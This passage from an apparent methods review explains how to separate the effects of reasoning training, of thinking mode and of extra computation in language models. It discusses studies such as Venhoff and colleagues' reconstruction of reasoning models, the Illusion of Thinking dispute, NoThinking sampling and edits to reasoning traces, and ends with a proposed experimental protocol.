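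The two versions that scored above direct answers hardly reasoned. With DAPO alone, the model stopped writing reasoning partway through training, and after the researchers penalized short responses, it repeated three or four sentences before answering. The Dr. GRPO version shortened its reasoning to superficial remarks, such as a claim that one idea was more recent, though the descriptions contained no dates. The other two versions kept writing coherent reasoning and scored below direct answers.

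Reasoning therefore probably does not explain the better scores on the independent test. Reinforcement learning may have produced judgments that transfer better than those learned from labels. Testing this would require a version trained by reinforcement learning to answer directly, like the one Yu and colleagues used. The versions also differed in their training data. For example, the explanations from papers covered only 170 pairs, while the direct-answer version learned from nine-tenths of a training set of more than 10,000 pairs, with the rest held out for tuning.

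Reasoning can also disappear when no program can check the answers. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a case in which the chain of thought shrank to about 10 tokens during reinforcement learning and never recovered. Training the model on reasoning beforehand kept the chain longer, but the results only matched those of ordinary fine-tuning.

The direct-answer copy can drift in the other direction and begin to reason, as Qwen3 did in the experiments on thinking leakage. Zhu and colleagues also multiplied the weight changes from training, without further training, to see what more drift would do. Accuracy rose to at most 72%, just under the original model's 74% with thinking on. At three times the trained change, 51% of the responses contained the marker that ends a block of thinking, even though no block was open. A hybrid model trained by reinforcement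 learning with thinking off is therefore a poor control unless the researchers also keep its answers short.

### Rebuilding reasoning models from their base models

Matched training measures how much reasoning training adds, but not what it changes inside the model. One way to study those changes is to give the base model parts of what the trained model learned and measure how much of the improvement this reproduces. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) did this for nine pairs of base and reasoning models in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*.

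They first used patterns in each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its thinking into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each category, they then found a direction in the base model's activations that pushes the base model toward that behavior. In the combined system, the base model writes the text. Wherever the two models would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine the category, and the system pushes the base model in the corresponding direction.

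The measure is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the combined system closes. It averaged about 76% for four models trained by reinforcement learning. For four models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the paper reports 11%, though its scores on all three mathematics tests average closer to 8%. The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where both reasoning models started from Qwen2.5-32B and reached similar accuracy:

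| Test and reasoning model | Base | Combined | Reasoning model | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% |
| GSM8K, distillation | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% |
| MATH-500, reinforcement learning | 61.1 | 81.8 | 95.8 | 60% |
| MATH-500, distillation | 61.0 | 66.4 | 97.5 | 15% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas distillation teaches new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has better support. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, the system closed about 77% of the gap, but only 20% to 28% when it chose categories at random, and it did worse than the base model alone when it pushed in random directions. The claim about distillation relies on a failure to rebuild the distilled models, and the researchers acknowledge that a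 better way of finding directions might succeed. The two kinds of reasoning model also come from different developers and were trained on different data, so the training method may not be the only cause of the difference between them.

A simpler intervention replaces individual words. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning alone, which raised its accuracy on 120 competition problems from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then had the base model write the solutions with various amounts of help:

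| How the base model wrote its solutions | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without help | 10.00 | 0% |
| Starting with the word "Alright" | 13.23 | 35% |
| The same start, then its own top choice wherever the two models' top choices differed | 14.74 | 51% |
| The same start, then the trained model's top choice at those points | 18.44 | 91% |
| Trained model on its own | 19.32 | 100% |

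The trained model begins nearly every solution with "Alright", and starting the base model's solutions with that word recovered a third of the gain from training. The two models' most likely tokens differed at only about 4% of positions, and using the trained model's token at those positions recovered nearly all of the gain. Always using the base model's own most likely token there helped much less, so the gain comes mostly from the trained model's different tokens. Power sampling, which shifts the base model toward its most likely continuations throughout a solution, gave no consistent gain on these problems.

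The assisted solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, so 4% is about 250 choices per solution, each made by a trained model with all the preceding text as input. Those choices can improve the results even if the base model could not have made them itself, so the 4% does not measure how much training changed the model's ability. The system of Venhoff and colleagues is stronger evidence that the base model already has the abilities, because the help it receives is only a choice among at most 15 directions and a strength for the push, and the base model still chooses the words.

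The assisted base model also kept some variety that the trained model had lost. With 256 attempts per problem, it solved 67.5% of the problems at least once, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning had raised the average success rate per attempt but made the model less likely to find some solutions that the base model could find.

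## Combined designs that separate training, thinking and computing cost

Even an experiment on a single model can confuse the effect of thinking with the effect of something else that changed at the same time. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Korean business assistant with 27 billion parameters. The assistant had to follow a written company policy and choose one of seven actions, such as answering, calling a tool, asking for confirmation or refusing. In one version the model wrote its choice as a JSON object, and in the other the researchers read the choice from a single token. On 300 requests under unfamiliar policies, the JSON version was right 85.3% of the time and the single-token version 70.7%.

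The output format seemed to be worth almost 15 points, but only the JSON version had thinking on. The researchers noticed this and ran all four combinations:

| | JSON object | Single token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Thinking off | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| Thinking on | 85.3% | 88.0% |

With thinking off, the two formats scored about the same (95% interval for the difference −4.3 to +4.0 points). Thinking added 14.7 points with JSON answers and 17.3 with single-token answers. It is unclear whether the format matters when thinking is on, because the two versions also had different instructions during thinking. Nine of the JSON answers were also unreadable and counted as errors, which explains most of the 2.7-point gap.

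On 2,800 requests like those in the model's training data, the version with thinking and JSON scored 93.5% and the version with neither scored 94.1%. A team that tested only familiar policies could have concluded that thinking did not help.

### Crossing training with thinking

The same design can separate reasoning training from thinking. Researchers train copies of a base model in two ways and run each copy with and without thinking, which gives all four values of Y(r, m). Here is an invented example:

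| | No thinking | Thinking | Effect of thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tuning | 40 | 52 | 12 |
| Reasoning training | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Effect of training | 15 | 18 | |

Thinking adds 12 points to the ordinary model and 15 to the reasoning model. Training adds 15 points without thinking and 18 with it. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of thinking:

[Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] = 15 − 12 = 3.

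Subtracting one training effect from the other gives the same number. The total effect is 70 − 40 = 30 points, of which 15 come from training alone, 12 from thinking alone and 3 from combining the two. A sibling pair would give only the scores of 40 and 70, and a thinking switch only those of 55 and 70.

Interactions are hard to measure because they combine the noise of four scores. If each cell used its own set of 1,000 questions, the interaction in this example would have a standard error of about 3.1 points, as large as the interaction. The 95% interval would exclude zero only with about 4,000 questions per cell. Using the same questions in every cell usually reduces the standard error.

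Han and colleagues also crossed thinking with training, but their training taught the model about policies, not how to reason. They trained three copies of the model on extra examples about the boundaries between particular actions, such as answering and calling a tool. They trained another three on the same number of tokens of random examples from the same field. Thinking raised accuracy from 72.1% to 88.7% after the random examples and from 75.2% to 86.9% after the targeted ones. The gain from thinking was therefore 4.9 points smaller after targeted training (95% interval 1.7 to 8.1), which suggests that targeted training and thinking partly substitute for each other.

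A ceiling could explain some of this. If no version of the model can score much above 89%, the version that starts higher has less room to improve. Han and colleagues calculate that a simple ceiling could account for at most 3.1 of the 4.9 points. When they had other models reword the requests, the interaction shrank to −3.4 points, with an interval that just reached zero. Thinking still had a large effect on the reworded requests, at 21.8 points.

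Studies that fill the four cells with different models can't measure the interaction properly. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that thinking consistently improved two measures of factual recall in Gemini and GPT-5 models trained to think. Step-by-step prompting had mixed effects in Gemma 3 and small positive ones in GPT-4.1, neither of which had that training. This could mean reasoning training makes thinking more useful for recalling facts. But the models also differ in size and data, and the researchers call the pattern suggestive but not conclusive.

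### Extra computation as a rival explanation

Even a complete crossed experiment doesn't show why thinking helps. The benefit may come only from the extra computation, and using that computation another way might work just as well. For example, a model could answer the same question ten times without thinking and take the most common answer.

Equal-budget comparisons give the thinking and non-thinking modes the same resources, but the result depends on which resource they equalize. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) sets the same limit on output length for both modes of Qwen3-8B on GSM8K. With a limit of 256 tokens, the model scored 87.5% with thinking off and 18.0% with it on. The limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses, and the few that finished were all correct. The gap therefore reflects thinking that was too long for the limit rather than poor reasoning.

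The two modes' scores became equal at a limit of 2,048 tokens, but thinking mode then used an average of 744 tokens and non-thinking mode 153. Setting the same limit therefore doesn't ensure that both modes use the same amount of compute. At 153 tokens per answer, the model was probably also reasoning in its visible non-thinking answers, so this mostly compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

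Methods that use the same number of tokens can still take different amounts of time. *Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2025) compares two ways of using 442,000 tokens on mathematics problems. Refining answers one after another scored 90.4, and working on several drafts in parallel before refining them scored 90.6. The first method had to generate all 442,000 tokens in sequence, while the second had to generate only 172,000 in sequence, so it could finish much sooner.

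### *The Illusion of Thinking* and its output limits

The best-known equal-budget comparison is *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on and off, so the weights were identical. They also compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which differ in training as described earlier.

Part of the comparison uses pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model produced n answers to a problem and c of them were correct, the estimate is

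pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@3 is 53%. Answers without thinking are shorter, so a fixed number of tokens pays for more of them.

On MATH-500, the thinking and non-thinking modes had similar pass@k for the same number of tokens. Thinking had an advantage on the 2024 AIME competition and a larger one on the 2025 competition. The larger advantage in 2025 means either that the newer problems needed more reasoning or that fewer of them had leaked into the training data. People had done better on the 2025 problems than on the 2024 ones, which makes the first explanation less likely.

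Shojaee and colleagues therefore turned to puzzles whose difficulty they could control. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. They found three regimes:

- On easy puzzles, the models did as well or better without thinking, and used fewer tokens.
- On puzzles of medium difficulty, thinking helped.
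- On hard puzzles, accuracy fell to zero in both modes, although thinking delayed the collapse.

Near the point of collapse, the reasoning models also began to use fewer thinking tokens as the puzzles got harder, even though they were still well below the 64,000-token limit.

Lawsen (2025) argued in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the collapse came from the design of the tests. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with N disks takes at least 2^N − 1 moves, and Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. Twelve disks therefore require about 41,000 tokens, and thirteen require about 82,000, which is over the limit. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models succeeded in under 5,000 tokens, though there were only a few trials. The original tests also included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs of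 people and a boat that holds three.

The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, but output limits can't explain most of the Tower of Hanoi failures. Models' accuracy collapsed at around eight disks, where the solution needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop before they reach the limit. In an appendix, Shojaee and colleagues replied that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves, long before length could matter. The Decoder reports that Lawsen's comment contained many mistakes and that Lawsen later said it was intended as a joke.

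Two later studies also suggest that output length is not the main problem. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, the model succeeded with as many as 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no model reached the 30,000-token output limit on the Tower of Hanoi, so the researchers concluded that the limit was not the main constraint.

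This dispute is mostly about whether reasoning models can solve hard puzzles and has less bearing on whether thinking helps. Both modes faced the same impossible River Crossing puzzles, which could only produce ties at zero. These puzzles exaggerated the third regime but could not have created the differences in the other two. Pass@k is a more serious limitation for anyone choosing between the modes, because it gives credit if any of the k answers is correct, even if nobody could tell which one.

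### Sampling several answers without thinking

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) measured both pass@k and the accuracy of a single chosen answer, mainly using the 32B version of Qwen that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Its NoThinking method skips the thinking by starting each reply with a thinking block that contains only the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The model then writes out a worked solution, so NoThinking is not a forced baseline.

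Without a limit on length, NoThinking used a fifth to a half as many tokens as thinking. It did equally well on two sets of theorem-proving problems. On the other tests, it was less accurate with a single answer but caught up as the number of sampled answers, k, increased. It also did much better than Qwen's ordinary instruct model on the AIME problems and a coding test. Much of what the model had learned from reasoning training therefore helped even without the thinking block.

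Ma and colleagues then limited both modes to the same number of tokens and made the model give a final answer when it reached the limit. On AMC 2023, another mathematics competition, NoThinking scored 51.3% and thinking 28.9% at about 700 tokens. At around 3,500 tokens, thinking scored higher when the model gave a single answer, but NoThinking scored higher once the model could give two. The exception was the coding test, where thinking scored higher even with a small budget, probably because skipping the thinking block hardly shortened the responses.

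These pass@k results overstate the benefit to a user who needs one answer. The table compares pass@k with the accuracy of a single answer chosen by a vote, weighted by the model's confidence in each response.

| Test and token limit | Pass@k: thinking | Pass@k: NoThinking | Chosen answer: thinking | Chosen answer: NoThinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | 73.3 | 77.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
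| AIME 2025, 3,500 | 40.0 | 53.7 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 |

On AIME 2025, NoThinking's lead shrinks from 13.7 points to 3.3, which is one problem out of 30. In theorem proving, by contrast, a computer can check every proof and pick out a correct one, and NoThinking with several samples matched full-length thinking in a seventh of the time and with a quarter of the tokens. Parallel sampling can also save time without a checker. On a set of olympiad problems, NoThinking with parallel sampling scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for a single answer with full-length thinking, and took a ninth of the time.

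### When to equalize cost

An equal-budget comparison is right for someone who has a fixed amount of money or time and wants the most accurate answers. It should equalize whatever is scarce, such as total tokens or waiting time, and use a realistic method of choosing among several answers.

Comparing thinking and non-thinking runs at equal token counts is the wrong way to estimate the effect of turning thinking on, because the extra tokens are a mediator and removing them removes part of the effect. Cutting thinking off early also leaves unfinished reasoning that the model would otherwise have completed.

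Researchers can report both the full effect of thinking and its advantage over using the same number of tokens another way. In the invented example, thinking raises the reasoning model's score from 55 to 70. Suppose that thinking uses ten times as many tokens, and that a vote among ten answers without thinking scores 61. The effect of thinking is still 15 points, but a user could get 6 of them by using the same number of tokens on repeated answers. The other 9 points are the advantage of thinking over the vote, and a better way of combining the ten answers would make this advantage smaller.

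### Changing the reasoning text

Comparing models at equal budgets also doesn't show whether thinking helps because of its content or just its length. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* by editing the thinking. They had five open-weight models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family, answer multiple-choice questions with thinking on. They then cut off each model's thinking after 10%, 20% and so on, put the shortened text back into the prompt and made the model answer immediately with one letter.

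Accuracy rose as the models saw more of their thinking. On GPQA Diamond, it was between 31% and 42% with none of the thinking and between 49% and 73% with all of it. To separate the effect of content from that of length, the researchers replaced the thinking with other text of the same length. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to no thinking, as a range across the five models and two tests.

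| Text given to the model | Change in points |
| --- | --- |
| Its own thinking | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Its thinking about another question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |

Length alone therefore had almost no effect, and reasoning about the wrong question was often harmful. The shuffled tokens probably helped because they included words that point to the answer.

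This is strong evidence that content matters, but it doesn't rule out that extra computation also helps. The models weren't trained to use random tokens, which may distract them. A complete chain of thought also often states its conclusion, so some of the benefit may come from copying that answer. Accuracy rose fastest in the last 40% of the thinking, which fits that explanation but would also happen if the decisive steps came near the end.

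The experiment also shows that thinking can make a model's answer worse. On GPQA Diamond, 7% to 11% of the questions went from right with no thinking to wrong with full thinking. Wrong reasoning can also mislead other models. Ballon and colleagues gave a model the first 80% of another, usually weaker, model's thinking on questions where the other model's answer at that point was wrong. The model that received this thinking repeated the wrong answer 50% to 66% of the time if it had to answer immediately, and 30% to 57% of the time if it could continue thinking.

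Editing a model's thinking doesn't always control its answer. To study output formats, Han and colleagues saved the model's thinking and then read its answer either as a single token or as JSON. As a check, they added a wrong conclusion to the end of the thinking. The model followed it 10% of the time with the single token and 50% with JSON. They had required 90%, so they discarded the experiment.

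An earlier attempt failed because the output format instruction also changed the thinking. The assistant thought for a median of 280 tokens when it had to name an action and 964 when it had no output instruction. Researchers who vary the answer format should check whether the thinking changed too.

### Finishing sooner or answering better

Cutting thinking off at a fixed point creates another problem, because one run may have finished while the other is still going. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) let each of the two gpt-oss models finish a question at low or medium effort, then stopped its high-effort run on the same question after the same number of tokens. The lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate than the stopped high-effort runs.

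It would be easy to conclude that lower effort produces better reasoning per token. But the lower-effort run determined the stopping point, so it had always finished, while the high-effort run was usually still thinking. To separate the two explanations, Carlon and colleagues also stopped all the runs at 512 tokens and sorted the pairs into four groups, according to which of the two runs had finished. If a group s contains a share P(s) of the pairs, and lower effort leads by D(s) within it, then

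overall lead = Σ P(s) × D(s).

Lower effort scored 2.8 to 19.0 points higher overall. Pairs in which only the lower-effort run had finished contributed 3.4 to 15.8 points to this difference. Pairs in which neither run had finished contributed −1.0 to 3.2 points, and no difference within this group was clearly above zero. The advantage of lower effort therefore came mainly from finishing sooner. High effort could be more accurate when it was allowed to finish.

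Telling Qwen3-14B to be concise and prioritize an early answer raised its accuracy at 512 tokens from 59.7% to 63.5% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The share of questions it had already finished and answered correctly rose from 18.2% to 31.9%. When neither the run with the instruction nor the run without it had finished, the one with the instruction was still 2.7 points more accurate (95% interval 0.6 to 5.0). At 2,048 tokens, the overall gain was only 1.0 point and could have been due to chance.

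The comparison of unfinished runs needs some caution because the instruction affects which runs are unfinished. Runs on easy questions finish sooner, so the comparison covers an unrepresentative set of questions that changes with the stopping point.

Accuracy at a deadline can also hide overconfidence. Completed lower-effort runs gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000 in 21% to 36% of cases, depending on the model, test and effort level. High-effort runs at the same point did so in 0.2% to 12% of cases. Carlon and colleagues recommend separately reporting correct answers finished before the deadline, accuracy when a run is stopped, the difference between unfinished runs, and the probability given to the correct answer.

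### A protocol for a full experiment

A study that could separate reasoning training, thinking and computing cost would combine these designs:

1. **Fix the estimand first.** Write down the contrast, the test, the scoring rule and what would count against the hypothesis. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, the benefit of targeted training for tool calls was 2.8, 9.9 or 15.7 points, depending on which calls counted as correct. Kou and colleagues, who ask whether reinforcement learning makes thinking models read "some" and "or" more literally, count their hypothesis as false if the change already appears after fine-tuning.
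2. **Use several base models** from different developers and in different sizes, because the effects may not be the same in all of them.
3. **Assign the training data at random.** Train copies of each base model on the same questions, with reasoning in one set of answers and not in the other. If the two copies can't share questions, divide the questions between them by lottery. A third copy should learn from extra direct answers until it has seen as many tokens as the reasoning copy.
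4. **Repeat every training run** with different random seeds. In the three pairs of runs behind the 9.9-point figure above, the gains were 22.9, 5.9 and 0.8 points.
5. **Test every copy with and without thinking**, and include a forced baseline. Use the same output format throughout.
6. **Set several thinking budgets**, including no limit, and record the tokens actually used. At each budget, add a vote among several answers without thinking that uses the same total number of tokens.
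7. **Keep some kinds of task out of training** and reword the test questions. Han and colleagues found a 12.4-point advantage for one output format on tool calls, but it fell to 2.6 points when other models reworded the requests.

With four base models, two kinds of training and three seeds, this requires 24 training runs, plus 12 for the extra control. The small number of base models limits the precision, and adding test questions would not solve this. If the effect of thinking varies between base models with a standard deviation of 4 points, the average over four models has a standard error of 2 points and a 95% interval of about 6 points on either side. That is enough to detect an effect of 15 points, but not an interaction of 3 points that varies as much between models.

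### Fallbacks without training

Researchers who can't train models have to answer a narrower question. The options below start with the one that leaves the fewest rival explanations.

| Rank | Comparison | What it can estimate | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open-weight model with thinking on and off | Effect of thinking in that model | Nothing about reasoning training |
| 2 | Proprietary model with thinking on and off | The same | Little control over the baseline or the thinking |
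| 3 | Always-on model at several effort levels | Effect of more thinking | No result without thinking |
| 4 | Sibling models or checkpoints with published training data | Effect of a developer's whole training program | Training data differ |
| 5 | Sibling models with unpublished training data | The same, less reliably | Unknown differences, uncertain lineage |
| 6 | Many unrelated models, with statistical adjustment | An adjusted group gap | Missing confounders and poor overlap |

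The fourth option is best for questions about reasoning training, which the first three can't answer. For questions about thinking, the first option should come before any comparison of separate models, even if that means testing fewer or weaker models.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can affect the result. Comparisons of separate reasoning and chat models had suggested that reasoning makes models much worse at what the study calls warm restraint, with differences of −1.9 to −2.7 on its scale. When the researchers switched thinking on and off in 11 models, none were significantly worse with thinking on, and three were significantly better. The average change was +0.17 (95% interval −0.17 to +0.57). The earlier gaps therefore probably came from other differences between the models, although switching thinking on and off can't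 rule out an effect of the reasoning training itself.

The second option ranks below the first partly because companies offer different controls. Madur had to use a token limit for Anthropic's model, effort levels for OpenAI's, thinking levels for Google's and an on-off setting for the two models on Together AI, a hosting service. Results from these controls are best reported separately for each model. With open weights, researchers can also force a direct answer, set the same token limits for every model and edit the thinking, which makes steps 5 and 6 of the protocol possible without training.
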